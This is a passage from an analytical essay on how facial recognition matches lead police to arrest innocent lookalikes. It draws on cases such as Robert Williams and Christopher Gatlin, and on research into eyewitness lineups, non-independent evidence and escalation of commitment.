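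If Yu and Wessler are right, police made the arrest before they had the evidence, so they could have explained it away only after the results arrived. Neither account gives the date of the results or the reasons detectives or prosecutors offered for continuing with the case, if they did continue. Woodbridge settled the lawsuit for $300,000 in 2024 without admitting wrongdoing, which leaves those questions open.

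The software may have made police too confident to wait for the laboratory, but a tip from a trusted informant could have had the same effect. The Schiedam prosecutors used no software, and they pursued Kees B despite DNA traces that pointed to an unknown third person. The Washington Post found no indication that anyone ever charged the man whose DNA and fingerprints matched those at the scene. Police might have ignored him because they were still convinced of Parks's guilt, or because they had lost interest in the case.

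### The right face on the wrong body

In other cases, the mismatch was visible without a laboratory test. Detroit police arrested Michael Oliver in July 2019 despite his tattoos and Porcha Woodruff in February 2023 despite her pregnancy, and New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 although he was eight inches too tall. Yu and Wessler describe all three differences as obvious reasons to question the match.

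They don't report what the officers thought of these differences. The officers may have compared only the faces. Many database photographs show little more than the head and shoulders, so a detective can apply for a warrant without knowing how tall the suspect is. The officers who make the arrest may never have seen the footage.

Missing features are also easy to overlook. *Biased evaluation of incriminating and exonerating (non)evidence* (2012) describes the feature positive effect, the tendency to give more weight to finding something than to failing to find it, even when its absence is just as informative. An officer who sees a tattoo on an offender will probably look for it on the suspect. She is less likely to notice that an offender's bare arms have no tattoos, and to remember this when she meets a suspect who has them.

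Officers may also have noticed the differences and explained them away. An officer can dismiss a witness's estimate of height by saying that the witness was frightened and guessed badly. Long sleeves can hide tattoos, and a loose coat can hide a pregnancy. These explanations are tempting partly because they are sometimes correct, but officers can often test them. If the footage shows the offender's bare forearms, for example, sleeves can't explain the missing tattoos.

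Investigators can explain away evidence of innocence without any special deference to machines. No algorithm named Kees B, and he did not match the surviving boy's description either. For Oliver, Woodruff and Trevis Williams, the public record is as consistent with ordinary fixation on a suspect as with excessive trust in software.

But a face search can make such mismatches more likely because it compares only faces. An innocent person at the top of the list will have a face like the offender's but may differ from him in every other way. A witness who saw the offender standing up has some idea of his height and build, and is less likely to pick out a man who is eight inches too tall. So even if the two leads are equally likely to be wrong, they may be wrong in different ways. No study appears to have compared how often each produces a suspect of the wrong height or build.

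This also makes comparing bodies a better test of a match than comparing faces again, because the faces will look alike whether or not the suspect is guilty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an eight-inch difference between the suspect's height and the culprit's estimated height would turn up for one in 100 guilty suspects, because the estimate was bad, and for one in ten innocent lookalikes. Finding that difference would reduce the probability of guilt in the robbery example from 40 per cent to about 6 per cent.

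### Why a match may be hard to take back

Sawyer says he got out of jail only because his wife drove 90 miles to confront a probation officer. According to The Washington Post, police had pressured the probation officer into falsely confirming that Sawyer was the attacker. The probation officer apologised and withdrew the statement. Scott Shellenberger, the state's attorney for Baltimore County, later said Sawyer had been "wronged" and police should never have arrested him.

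Pressing someone to confirm a suspicion is an old failing, and police can do it whether the first name came from software or a neighbour. The case therefore doesn't show that the software made officers more stubborn, but it does show that a human source is easier to challenge. "How do I beat a machine?" Sawyer asked. His wife could find the probation officer, argue with him and get him to admit his mistake, which nobody could have done with the software.

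Research on corrections gives some reason to think that this difference matters, although no experiment has tested it with face matches. *Debriefing works* concludes from earlier studies that a correction must refute the specific false claim, and that a general one is typically not enough. The standard warning on a match report, that the result is only a lead, is general. A detective who reads it learns that some matches are wrong, but gets no reason to think that this one is. A witness can give her a specific reason for doubt by admitting that he saw the offender only from behind, which software can't do on its own.

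The detective may also have no explanation for the match. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) reviews evidence that people rely less on a retracted claim if they are given another account of what happened, though the claim often still influences them. When a witness is wrong, a detective can usually think of a reason, such as bad light or a grudge. An alibi suggests that the software was wrong but doesn't explain why it matched this man. A good explanation is that he was the closest lookalike among millions of photographs, but that explanation helps only if she knows how such searches work.

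A source's reputation may also keep influencing people after its claim is corrected. In an experiment by Hey and colleagues, 435 people read a fictitious news report about the closure of a waterworks, in which one source made a claim and another later retracted it. Each source was either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. The retracted claim kept more influence over participants when they knew beforehand that its original source was credible, but credibility made no difference when they learned about it only after reading the statements.

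A detective who has heard that her software came first in a benchmark may trust it as the readers trusted the journalist. If so, warning her about its limits would help more before she sees the suspect's name than after. The credibility of the retraction also mattered, and police may regard a suspect's relatives as the least credible source of all. The experiment shows that trusted sources leave a stronger impression, but its sources were journalists and bloggers, so it doesn't show whether software can be a trusted source too.

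The authority of an institution could have a similar effect. In *The impact of institutional authority on forensic evidence evaluation*, 133 participants assessed one sound and one unsound expert report, and on average could not reliably tell them apart. When they failed to recognise a report as flawed, they examined it less critically if it came from a well-known and reputable institution. People might also examine an algorithm's match less critically if a state laboratory reported it, but the same would apply to a human examiner's opinion from that laboratory.

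*Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics*, from the trade publication Biometric Update, argues that the police are usually at fault rather than the technology, which is, if anything, "too good at its job" because it finds people who look so much like the suspect. The article is right that officers could have seen Oliver's tattoos however the software worked. But a program that supplies convincing lookalikes without explaining its choice also makes the officers' task harder, even if they trust it no more than they would a person.

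Opacity might also make a match easier to give up. In Anderson and colleagues' research, students held on to false beliefs more firmly when they had written an explanation for them. A match alone gives a detective little to build an explanation from, because it includes no motive or account of how the suspect came to be there. A witness who says that the suspect had quarrelled with the victim provides much of that explanation at once. A detective may therefore find an opaque match easiest to give up on the first day, before she has looked into the suspect's life and worked out a story.

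## How a single match produces further evidence that only seems independent

On the first day, a detective may have nothing against her suspect except the match. A week later, she may also have compared his photograph with the still and decided that they show the same man, and a witness may have picked him out of a lineup. The case now looks stronger than it is, because all three pieces of evidence depend on the man's resemblance to the offender. Separate sources seldom agree by accident, but the software chose him for that resemblance, and the detective and the witness would probably have noticed it even if he were an innocent lookalike.

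### What each agreement adds

In the robbery example, the top name had a 40 per cent chance of being right. Now a witness sees that man's photograph among five fillers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60 per cent of the time, and pick an innocent one 10 per cent of the time if he looks no more like the robber than the fillers do. A pick has a likelihood ratio of 6, so by Bayes' rule it raises the odds of guilt from 0.67 to 4, a probability of 80 per cent.

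But suppose a suspect found by a face search looks so much like the robber that half of all witnesses would pick him even if he were innocent. The likelihood ratio is then only 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2, and the probability rises from 40 per cent to about 44. The witness may be equally honest and sure in both cases.

A detective can multiply the usual likelihood ratios of two pieces of evidence only if the first doesn't change the probability of the second, whether the suspect is guilty or innocent. A face search breaks this condition because the innocent people it selects are the ones a witness is most likely to mistake for the offender.

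Her own comparison of the photographs adds even less. Suppose she would see a strong likeness in 95 per cent of guilty suspects, 10 per cent of innocent people chosen without regard to their looks, and 90 per cent of innocent people whom the software ranked first. The table compares how sure she should be after each step with how sure she would be if she treated the steps as independent.

| Evidence so far | Treated as independent | Allowing for the resemblance |
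|---|---|---|
| The match | 40% | 40% |
| The detective sees a likeness | 86% | 41% |
| The witness picks him | 97% | 46% |

She is now almost certain that the man is guilty, when he is slightly more likely to be innocent. If the time-clock record from the earlier example then turns up, she will still think he is 60 per cent likely to be guilty, when the correct figure is about 3 per cent. Her estimate is wrong only because she counted one resemblance three times. She gave the alibi its full weight and has no special faith in computers.

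The comparison could still have helped clear him. If she had seen no strong likeness, the odds of guilt should have halved, because that result occurs with 5 per cent of guilty suspects and 10 per cent of innocent ones. Evidence unrelated to his face, such as stolen goods in his flat, would have kept its full value.

### The features Robert Williams shared with a thief

Someone stole watches from a high-end shop in Detroit, and the state police ran a poor surveillance image of his face through facial recognition software. According to Argueta and colleagues, the software returned 243 candidates. The examiner, Jennifer Coulson, chose the ninth-ranked one, an old driving licence photo of Robert Williams, who was innocent.

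In her deposition, Coulson listed five features that she thought matched the thief's. According to The Washington Post, they were the facial hair, the thickness of the lips, the thickness of the cheeks, the fissure of the lips and "the presence of the sclera of the eyes". The sclera is the white of the eye, which nearly every candidate would have had. The other likenesses may have been real, but many of the candidates could have shared them. If one man in five had each feature, and the features were unrelated, only one man in 3,125 would have all five. But if four in five people on the candidate list had each one, because the software had selected them for looking like the thief, about 80 of the 243 would have all five.

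The length of Coulson's list probably made her task harder. Argueta and colleagues describe an experiment in which Australian government face examiners worked through lists of 10, 50 or 100 candidates. With longer lists, they wrongly accepted more people and found the right person less often. Coulson's list was more than twice as long as the longest list tested. Practice seems to reduce errors. In *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong* (2026), a set of lecture slides, the psychologist Ryan Fitzgerald gives error rates for professional reviewers from the same research, ranging from 24 per cent for those with the lightest daily workload to 10 per cent for those with the heaviest.

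Coulson used her own judgement rather than simply deferring to the software, since she passed over eight faces that it had ranked higher than the one she chose. But she was choosing only among faces that the software had already selected for their likeness to the thief.

Detroit police then showed a security guard a photo lineup that included Williams's old licence photograph, and the guard picked him. Fitzgerald points out that the guard had never witnessed the crime. The guard therefore had no memory of the thief, and could at most compare Williams's photograph with images of the thief, as the software and Coulson had already done.

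Wessler (2024) writes in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* that the warrant rested solely on the match and the lineup. In January 2020, officers arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters and held him for thirty hours, according to Open Casebook's *Excerpts from the Amended Complaint in Williams v. City of Detroit*. His lawsuit, which the city settled in 2024, alleged that the detective misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant application, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*.

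### Why witnesses pick the lookalike

Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University who studies eyewitness mistakes, compares a lineup to an experiment in the Association for Psychological Science's *Injecting Science Into Police Lineups*. The investigator is like a researcher, and the hypothesis is that the suspect committed the crime. The fillers, who are known to be innocent, make the lineup a real test. A witness who guesses in a six-person lineup has only a one-in-six chance of picking the suspect, and if she picks a filler, police know she is wrong. *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* explains that good fillers protect an innocent suspect by drawing mistaken choices away from him.

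Witnesses often pick the wrong person. Fitzgerald puts the rate of mistaken identification at 50 per cent in laboratory studies. In 6,734 lineups from field studies, witnesses picked a filler 24 per cent of the time. Rouse's *Witness-Washing Facial Recognition Technology* cites the same review for a figure of 37 per cent, which is probably the share among witnesses who picked somebody. Neither field figure counts picks of an innocent suspect as mistakes, because police usually can't tell that the witness was wrong.

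If half of witnesses pick someone when the offender is absent, and they spread their choices evenly over six photographs, an innocent suspect has about an 8 per cent chance of being picked. That is close to the 10 per cent in the example of a fair lineup.

Wells argues that a suspect from a face search doesn't get this protection. The software may have found someone so similar to the offender that many people couldn't tell them apart, and police who put him in a lineup may in effect "trick" the witness, whether or not they realise it. "Of course they're going to pick him," he told The Washington Post. According to Wessler, Detroit's police chief also acknowledged after Porcha Woodruff's arrest that going straight from a match to a lineup can "taint" the lineup.

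In July 2026, Argueta and colleagues published what they describe as the first experiment to test this. They had 104 people at the University of Notre Dame study a photograph of a man and then sort eight other photographs by whether they showed him. After a one-minute break, each participant saw a lineup of six faces, one at a time, and said whether each was the man. The same five fillers appeared with either the man or the best wrong match from a database of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 photographs. The fillers looked somewhat like the man, but the researchers had left out the closest matches.

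When the right man was present, participants picked him 54.9 per cent of the time. The last column below shows how far a pick should raise a 40 per cent chance of guilt, based on that figure.

| Photographs searched | Picked the lookalike | Picked a filler | Chance of guilt after a pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 82% |
| 5,000 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 81% |
| 24,000 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 64% |

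With the two smaller databases, witnesses were only slightly more likely to pick the lookalike than any one filler. With the largest, they picked him more than twice as often as the average filler. A pick was then much weaker evidence than in a fair lineup, though still stronger than in the invented example where it raised the probability only to 44 per cent.

Police search far larger databases, so their lookalikes may be closer and their lineups worse, but the experiment can't show by how much. Going from 500 photographs to 5,000 made almost no difference, and the researchers used only six lookalikes from the largest database, so one or two near-doubles could account for much of the increase. The participants had also just spent several minutes studying the man's face, whereas a witness who glimpsed an offender months ago might find a lookalike harder to reject, or might remember so little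 that she picks almost at random.

Argueta and colleagues also conclude that larger databases make witnesses more confident in their mistakes, but the evidence is weaker. Witnesses who picked someone rated their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 10, at an average of 6.2 with the largest database, 5.4 with the middle one and 5.8 with the smallest. Only the difference between the largest and the middle one was statistically reliable, and the averages include people who picked a filler. Confidence was clearly higher, at 7.5, when the right man was in the lineup, so it was still somewhat informative.

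Better fillers would solve only part of the problem. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Eyewitness Identification* (2025) recommends fillers who match the witness's description of the offender. But a description such as "white, in his mid-twenties, with brown hair and a goatee" fits many men, and the software has selected one whose face matches the offender's in much finer detail. Police could instead choose fillers who look as much like the offender as the suspect does. That would protect an innocent suspect, but Rouse cites a finding that witnesses identify the real culprit less often when the fillers are too similar to him.

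Argueta and colleagues list nine wrongful arrests in which a witness picked the wrong person after a face search. One of those arrested was Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles from the Florida restaurant where a man had tried to lure a child. According to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, police obtained the warrant using only a possible match from grainy photographs and a restaurant employee's choice from a lineup. These cases can't show how often lineups fail, because police may never make an arrest when a witness rejects the lookalike.

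### How Christopher Gatlin became the man on the platform

A match can also affect a lineup through the officers who run it. In late 2020, two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform in Pagedale, on the edge of St. Louis. Feldman suffered a brain injury and remembered almost nothing. The Washington Post reports that Matthew Shute, a county transit detective, studied grainy videos, asked around at homeless shelters and called Feldman repeatedly without finding a suspect.

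Months later, Shute ran a face search with a still from a camera on the side of a parked bus. One attacker had his hood up, and a surgical mask hid part of his face. According to the program's manual, accurate matches required a high-quality image, and under the city's policy the program's results were considered "nonscientific". The program searched more than 250,000 police photographs and returned several possible matches. One was Christopher Gatlin, a 29-year-old father of four with no apparent connection to the scene. He was in the database because of earlier arrests for traffic violations and on a burglary charge that prosecutors later dropped.

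On 9 August 2021, officers took photographs of Gatlin and five other men to Feldman's apartment building. Feldman told them he still remembered very little, but he narrowed the photographs down to two. He then put Gatlin's on the discard pile and pointed to the other man, who had a notably lighter complexion, saying, "I want to say it's him."

The detectives didn't accept this straight away. Feldman brought Gatlin's photograph back and said he wasn't sure which of the two it was. Matthew Welle, a city detective, told him to think about the attacker's complexion, hair and clothing. When Feldman said the man might have worn a hat or a stocking cap, Welle encouraged him to cover parts of the photographs with his hands and picture both men wearing one. Feldman then chose Gatlin and looked at Welle, who said "Okay!" and had him circle the photograph and sign his name.

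A witness with no memory of an attacker is as likely to pick an innocent man as a guilty one, so his choice has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the estimated probability of guilt. If the detectives thought Feldman did remember something, they should have counted his first choice in Gatlin's favour. They ignored it, and his second choice was the only evidence they had when they filed the complaint six days later.

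Gatlin couldn't pay the $75,000 bond. He spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. An officer's body camera had recorded the lineup, and a police report mentioned the video, but the prosecutor learned of it only when the officer mentioned it at a deposition months after the arrest. Judge Brian May watched it at a hearing in February 2024 and immediately ruled that the identification could not be used in court. He found that the detectives had pushed Feldman for a statement even though Feldman said he couldn't remember. They had also brought a third officer to run the lineup impartially, but Welle had interfered by suggesting which photograph showed their suspect.

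At the same hearing, Gatlin's lawyer, Brooke Lima, reviewed the surveillance image, the search and the lineup with Shute and asked whether he believed this was a reliable way to identify a suspect. "I do not," he said. He also agreed that it had been improper to steer the witness. Prosecutors dropped the charges that March. Gatlin later sued the police, and ID Tech Wire's *Amazon named defendant in St. Louis Rekognition false-arrest suit* (2026) reports that he has since added Amazon Web Services as a defendant. The company says its terms prohibit police from using the software in criminal investigations.

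Gatlin's resemblance to the attacker may have had little to do with Feldman's choice, since Feldman first preferred a man with a lighter complexion. The match seems to have influenced him through the detectives, who knew which man they suspected. This could happen with any lead, as could the pressure on the probation officer in Alonzo Sawyer's case. The judge described one of the detectives as "over zealous" to solve the crime.

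In an example from the National Academies, two witnesses identified Uriah Courtney as the rapist. The officer running the lineup knew who the suspect was and could have unintentionally revealed it. Courtney's goatee was also the most conspicuous in the lineup. At first the victim was "not sure" and put her confidence at 60 per cent, but by the trial she said she would never forget his face. Courtney served eight years of a life sentence before DNA tests excluded him.

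### Which leads spoil a lineup

Fitzgerald argues that the problem arises when police suspect someone because of his appearance. In his counterexample, investigators wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, an American, to the 2004 Madrid train bombings through a fingerprint that belonged to Ouhnane Daoud. People with similar fingerprints don't generally have similar faces, so a witness who had seen Daoud would have had no special reason to pick Mayfield, and a lineup could have exposed the mistake. A lineup could also expose a malicious tip about a neighbour who looks nothing like the offender.

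Some leads from people undermine a lineup as much as a face search does. One victim saw Thomas Haynesworth in the street and wrongly identified him as her attacker, and four other victims then picked him out of police lineups. Those four identifications were not independent of the first, since police had put him in the lineups because the first victim thought he looked like her attacker. If he resembled the man who had attacked the others, they were likely to make the same mistake.

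Software probably makes this problem more common. Rouse argues that before face recognition, police were very unlikely to show a witness a stranger who happened to look strikingly like the offender, whereas the software is designed to find such people. The closest human equivalent may be broadcasting a still on the news, where many viewers compare the face with those they remember. But viewers who call in usually name someone they know, and people recognise familiar faces much better than unfamiliar ones. Viewers may therefore be wrong less often, though no experiment appears to have compared lineups that began with a viewer's tip with those that began with a software match.

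### When the court sees only the witness

A jury can take the resemblance into account only if it knows how police found the suspect. Rouse calls it "witness-washing" when police find a suspect with an algorithm, have a witness confirm the choice, and then present the identification as the witness's alone. The witness may not know about the search either.

Some courts have treated the search as irrelevant. In *Geiger v. State* (2017), a Maryland appeals court wrote that the software's reliability "does not matter" because the software only guided the investigator and was not itself evidence. This reasoning fails for a face search, because an unreliable search can pick out an innocent person who looks like the offender, and a later comparison of the two faces can then seem to confirm the match. The reasoning would work for a fingerprint search, which doesn't select suspects by their appearance.

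In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court held that the reason police suspected someone was irrelevant to whether the lineup was unduly suggestive. But it overturned a lower court's refusal to give the defendant information about the face search, so it treated the technology as relevant to other parts of the case.

In *Lynch v. State* (2018), two undercover Florida detectives bought crack cocaine and photographed the seller. The software suggested Willie Lynch, with one star beside his picture as a measure of likelihood, but the analyst did not know how many stars were possible. At the trial, one detective said he had got the name "through investigation". Lynch complained on appeal that prosecutors had not disclosed the other people the software returned. The court rejected his complaint, partly because the jury had compared the detectives' photograph with Lynch himself before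 convicting him. Lynch may well have been guilty, since the detectives had met the seller in person. But the jurors repeated the software's comparison, which an innocent lookalike could also have passed.

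## Why commitment to the suspect grows after an arrest

Prosecutors dropped the charges against Christopher Gatlin more than two and a half years after a detective steered the witness during a lineup. In that time, several officials could have noticed how little evidence there was and released him. An arrest may make officials less willing to release a suspect, because doing so means admitting that police jailed the wrong man. Keeping him in jail for that reason would be escalation of commitment. Most research on escalation concerns money, not suspects, and the result of its most famous experiment has been hard to replicate.

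### A failing division and an unfinished plane

In 1976 the organisational psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to act as the financial vice-president of a company with falling earnings. Some first chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, should get an extra $10 million for research. The others read that someone else had already chosen. All the students then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or got worse, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

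Students who had picked the division themselves and then saw it do badly gave it about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave the chosen division about $8 million to $9 million. Staw thought the students in the first group were trying to justify their original decision, since the division's recovery would prove them right.

In escalation experiments, nobody can say how much funding a struggling division deserved. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt explain in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (2012) that researchers therefore compare people who made the first funding decision with people who didn't, and treat the difference as escalation. Similarly, a detective's continued suspicion of a man after she arrests him is evidence of escalation only if she is more suspicious than a colleague would be after reading the same file without arresting anyone.

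A closely related mistake is to count sunk costs, which are money, time or effort that people have already spent and can't get back. Suppose a detective has put 200 hours into a case against a man whose time-clock record has cut the probability of his guilt to 3 per cent, and preparing for trial would take another 50. She can't recover the 200 hours, so only the 50 should affect her decision. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, found that people often count what they have already spent. They asked students whether an airline company should spend its last $1 million of research money on a plane that radar couldn't detect, although a competitor was already selling a better one. 85 per cent said yes when the company had already spent $9 million on the plane, compared with 17 per cent when it had spent nothing.

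The earlier spending also made students more optimistic. In another version, they estimated the finished plane's chance of financial success at 41 per cent if the company had already invested in it and 34 per cent if it hadn't. Arkes and Blumer couldn't tell whether this optimism caused people to continue or resulted from their decision to do so. Either way, a detective who felt she had put too much work into a case to drop it might also come to think the case was stronger, which would be bad for the suspect.

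In their best-known experiment, a university theatre sold season tickets at three prices, chosen at random for each buyer. Over the first half of the season, people who had paid the full $15 used 4.1 tickets on average, while those with a discount of $2 or $7 used 3.3. The difference disappeared in the second half. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and the result was statistically significant only in a test for an effect in the predicted direction.

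These experiments give less support to the idea that people are defending their own decision. The students had played the president of the airline company. When other students read about a company in which they had no role, 64 per cent still wanted to finish the plane, and only 5 per cent wanted to start it. Having a role made people somewhat more willing to continue, but most of the effect didn't depend on it. In another pair of questions, about half of the students preferred a $100 ski trip to a $50 one they expected to enjoy more. They did so just as often when both trips were prizes, so some of them may have taken the higher price as a sign of quality. Arkes and Blumer drew no firm conclusion about personal involvement.

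### Which part of the effect survives

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers repeated Staw's experiment with 365 Polish speakers and found no escalation (*Economics and Business Review*, 2021). Participants put more money into whichever division was doing better, whether or not they had made the first choice. The sample was one and a half times the size of Staw's, so a lack of participants is not a good explanation for the different result.

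But Białek and colleagues had left out one step. In the original, students who made the first decision also wrote a brief justification of it. The researchers thought this was irrelevant to the hypothesis and likely to confuse the result by improving people's memory of what they had read. The step may matter a great deal for police work. In the experiments about firefighters, students held on to a false belief more firmly if they had written an explanation for it, and a detective who applies for a warrant has to write down why she suspects the man. If writing a justification produces much of the escalation, we can learn little about her from the Polish result. Nobody has tested the effect of writing a justification in an investigation.

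Other attempts have had mixed results. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, recreated the situation with standard methods from experimental economics. Participants reacted differently to bad news about an investment when the news came with a financial loss and they had made the investment themselves. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a study with plans registered in advance, found partial support for Staw. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's online record of replications, lists the Polish study as a failure and one 2022 result as mixed.

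The effect of responsibility is therefore probably real in some conditions, but smaller or less dependable than Staw's figures suggest. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), an experiment with 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility contributed to escalation but that people could also escalate without it.

Researchers have also corrected a common assumption about escalation, that people responsible for a failure avoid information that might show they were wrong. According to Schultze and colleagues, this assumption rested mostly on a single 1987 study, whose materials had a flaw that could have produced the result. They repeated the study with many more participants and then ran two improved versions. In all three experiments, people who had made the failing decision looked for information in much the same way as people who hadn't.

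The difference appeared when people judged what they had found. In the last two of the four experiments, participants responsible for the first decision judged information that supported further investment too favourably, which partly explained why they invested more. Schultze and colleagues suggest that people can easily avoid a one-sided search by making sure they look at both sides, but may be unaware that they are judging one side more harshly. If detectives are similar, an officer who has made an arrest might readily request the suspect's bank records and then find a reason to doubt them. But the participants, like those in O'Brien's experiments, chose from prepared options, whereas a detective has to think of requesting the bank records.

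People who choose a course of action also tend to like it more than others do. *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) reports two experiments in which this preference accounted for the whole effect of responsibility on reinvestment. Participants who had not made the first decision but agreed with it reinvested about as much as those who had made it. A colleague who takes over a case may therefore persist as long as the first detective if the match convinces her too.

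### Police officers, prosecutors and judges

The closest test with police is Lidén, Gräns and Juslin's *The Presumption of Guilt in Suspect Interrogations* (2018). They gave 12 one-page cases, based on real ones, to 60 Swedish police officers with one to 39 years of experience as investigators. In one case, a woman said her partner had thrown her against a wall, and he said she had invented it because he was leaving her. The researchers had pretested the cases to make sure people would disagree about whether to apprehend the suspect, which is the first step towards an arrest in Swedish law.

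In four of the cases, officers decided for themselves whether to apprehend the suspect. In another four they read a colleague's decision, and in the last four a prosecutor's. They then wrote six questions for the suspect's interrogation. After learning that the suspect had denied the crime or, in two of the cases, confessed, they rated how trustworthy the statement was.

Assessors who didn't know about the decisions scored each question from 1 (assumes innocence) to 7 (assumes guilt), with 4 as neutral. "Why did you point a gun at the plaintiff?" assumed guilt, because the suspect disputed pointing a gun. The table gives the average scores.

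| Who decided | Questions if apprehended | Questions if not | Trust if apprehended | Trust if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The officer | 5.30 | 4.22 | 2.83 | 3.66 |
| A colleague | 5.17 | 4.47 | 3.22 | 3.30 |
| A prosecutor | 5.22 | 4.57 | 3.22 | 2.96 |

Officers asked questions that assumed guilt more strongly when the suspect had been apprehended, no matter who had made the decision. The researchers assigned the decisions attributed to a colleague or a prosecutor, so stronger evidence can't explain the difference in those cases. Officers could reasonably have taken a colleague's decision as a sign of guilt, but the colleague had only the same page of information that they had.

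The questions for apprehended suspects hardly changed when someone else had made the decision; their average score fell from 5.30 to about 5.2. Officers' trust in what suspects said changed more. They trusted suspects they had apprehended themselves clearly less than those they had let go, but when a colleague had decided, they trusted both groups almost equally. This fits Schultze and colleagues' finding that responsibility for an investment changed how people judged information but not how they looked for it.

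The evidence about trust is weaker than it looks, though. An officer who disbelieves a suspect from the start is more likely to apprehend him, so the distrust may have come before the decision to apprehend. Lidén and colleagues checked that officers hadn't simply apprehended the suspects in cases that generally provoked more accusing questions, but different officers may still have formed different impressions of the same case and acted on them. The trust ratings also mix denials with a few confessions, and distrusting a confession would favour the suspect.

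The researchers repeated the experiment with 60 law and psychology students and found an even larger difference in their questions. Again, it hardly mattered who had made the decision. When officers or students chose questions from a prepared list instead of writing their own, whether the suspect had been apprehended had no significant effect on their choices. Lidén and colleagues think choosing questions leaves people more mental capacity to notice when one assumes guilt. The list may also have helped by offering neutral questions that an officer wouldn't have thought of.

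The same three researchers studied officials at later stages. Forty Swedish prosecutors showed no bias before they decided whether to press charges. Once they had charged a suspect, they were less likely to think the case needed more investigation, and the investigation they did suggest was more likely to confirm guilt. This may reflect their role as much as any wish to defend their decision, since prosecutors have to argue in court for the charges they bring.

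In the third study, 64 judges were more inclined to find a defendant guilty if they had ordered his detention themselves than if a colleague had done so. Changing the judge between the detention hearing and the trial may therefore help more than changing the interrogator after an arrest. But judges tend to detain the people whose guilt seems clearest to them, so this comparison has the same weakness as the officers' trust ratings.

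Lidén and colleagues nevertheless recommend a different interrogator whenever possible. *Vicarious Entrapment* (Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2009) suggests that an ordinary handover may not be enough. In its first experiment, 55 students took over from someone who had put money into the wrong division. Those asked to imagine how he had thought and felt put more money into that division than those asked to stay objective. In another experiment, 33 economics students escalated more if they had first written about working with others than if they had written about working alone. They also felt worse about themselves after learning of their predecessor's failure.

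These samples are small, and two of the three results only just reached statistical significance. But a detective who takes over a case from a colleague at the next desk has probably discussed it with him and sympathised with his difficulties, which is close to what the researchers asked students to imagine. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions*, examined advice of this kind in a working organisation and found only conditional support. People may also persist simply because someone has paid. Quartz's *Sunk costs make us feel chained to other people’s bad decisions too* reports experiments by Christopher Olivola, a marketing professor at Carnegie Mellon University, in which participants were more likely to keep watching a boring film in a hotel if their travelling companion had paid for it.

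### Whether software gives officials less to defend

If people escalate their commitment to justify their own decisions, a detective might defend a software match less stubbornly than a suspect she picked herself. If an alibi turns up, she can blame the program, whereas an officer who followed a hunch would have to admit poor judgement. Arkes and Blumer's students were more willing to abandon the plane when they had no role in the company, and the Swedish officers' trust in a suspect depended less on decisions other people had made.

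The opposite is at least as plausible, because software may give the detective a respectable reason to continue. Telling a supervisor that the suspect "came up in the system" is easier than defending a hunch, and if the case collapses, she can say she followed the best available technology. The police report that called an uncorroborated result a "100% match" already reads like this kind of justification.

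Neither prediction has much direct evidence. The second assumes that people persist partly because they can explain themselves to others, and research on accountability hasn't settled whether this matters. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* reports that a 2021 study could not reproduce earlier findings about how accountability affects escalation, even after the researchers made participants more accountable.

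A detective can easily blame the software for a wrong match while the match is still only a lead, but this becomes harder after an arrest. Even if the software supplied the name, a detective has by then compared the photographs, a prosecutor has approved the charge and a judge has signed the warrant, so each has a decision to defend. If an alibi then turns up, blaming the software doesn't explain why nobody checked, and the detective's own mistake is more embarrassing than the software's.

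Blaming the software can still help the police department. Fargo's police chief stopped his officers from using the system that had produced Angela Lipps's name, which he could do without conceding that she was innocent.

Officials can also have good reasons of their own to persist, unrelated to sunk costs. Releasing a suspect may lead to a complaint, a lawsuit or a reprimand, and a careful decision-maker is supposed to consider such future consequences. A detective who keeps an innocent man in jail to avoid them may be judging her own interests accurately. Neither teaching her about the sunk-cost fallacy nor giving her better software would change her mind.

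### How a possible match becomes a suspect

The standard warning that a match is only a lead applies to a particular search, with its own picture and list of candidates, but officials tend to pass on the name without these details. Someone told only that the state police had matched Robert Williams would not have known that the software ranked eight other people above him.

A reply on a national mailing list first named Kimberlee Williams as a match. As police in Maryland passed the match along, it became a statement that she was "a suspect in" another county's investigation.

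That statement was true, but it implied something that had not happened. An officer who reads it will probably assume that detectives in the other county examined the evidence and found something against her. If she also resembles the woman in the officer's own pictures, the two counties will seem to have identified her independently. But both got her name from the same search, so the second county's suspicion added no evidence unless the first county had found something new.

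Losing this information can mislead even an officer who reasons perfectly. In the robbery example, the top name from a face search had a 40 per cent chance of being right, and a time-clock record cut that to just under 3 per cent. Suppose the detective passes the name to another department with a note saying only that the man "has been identified". The officer there may assume that a witness who knew the robber named him. In the earlier comparison, suspects named by such witnesses were guilty 95 per cent of the time. Starting from that figure, she would put the probability of guilt at 43 per cent after seeing the same time-clock record, and would have good grounds to keep suspecting him.

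The officer doesn't know that software was involved, so her commitment to the suspect doesn't come from any special faith in it. An experiment that told people where a lead came from would miss this effect. The same thing could happen with an anonymous tip, which becomes "information received" and then "a suspect". But most people already know what is wrong with an anonymous tip, so an officer who asks where the name came from will quickly see the problem. To judge a face match, she would also need to know the quality of the picture, the size of the database and how many candidates the software returned.

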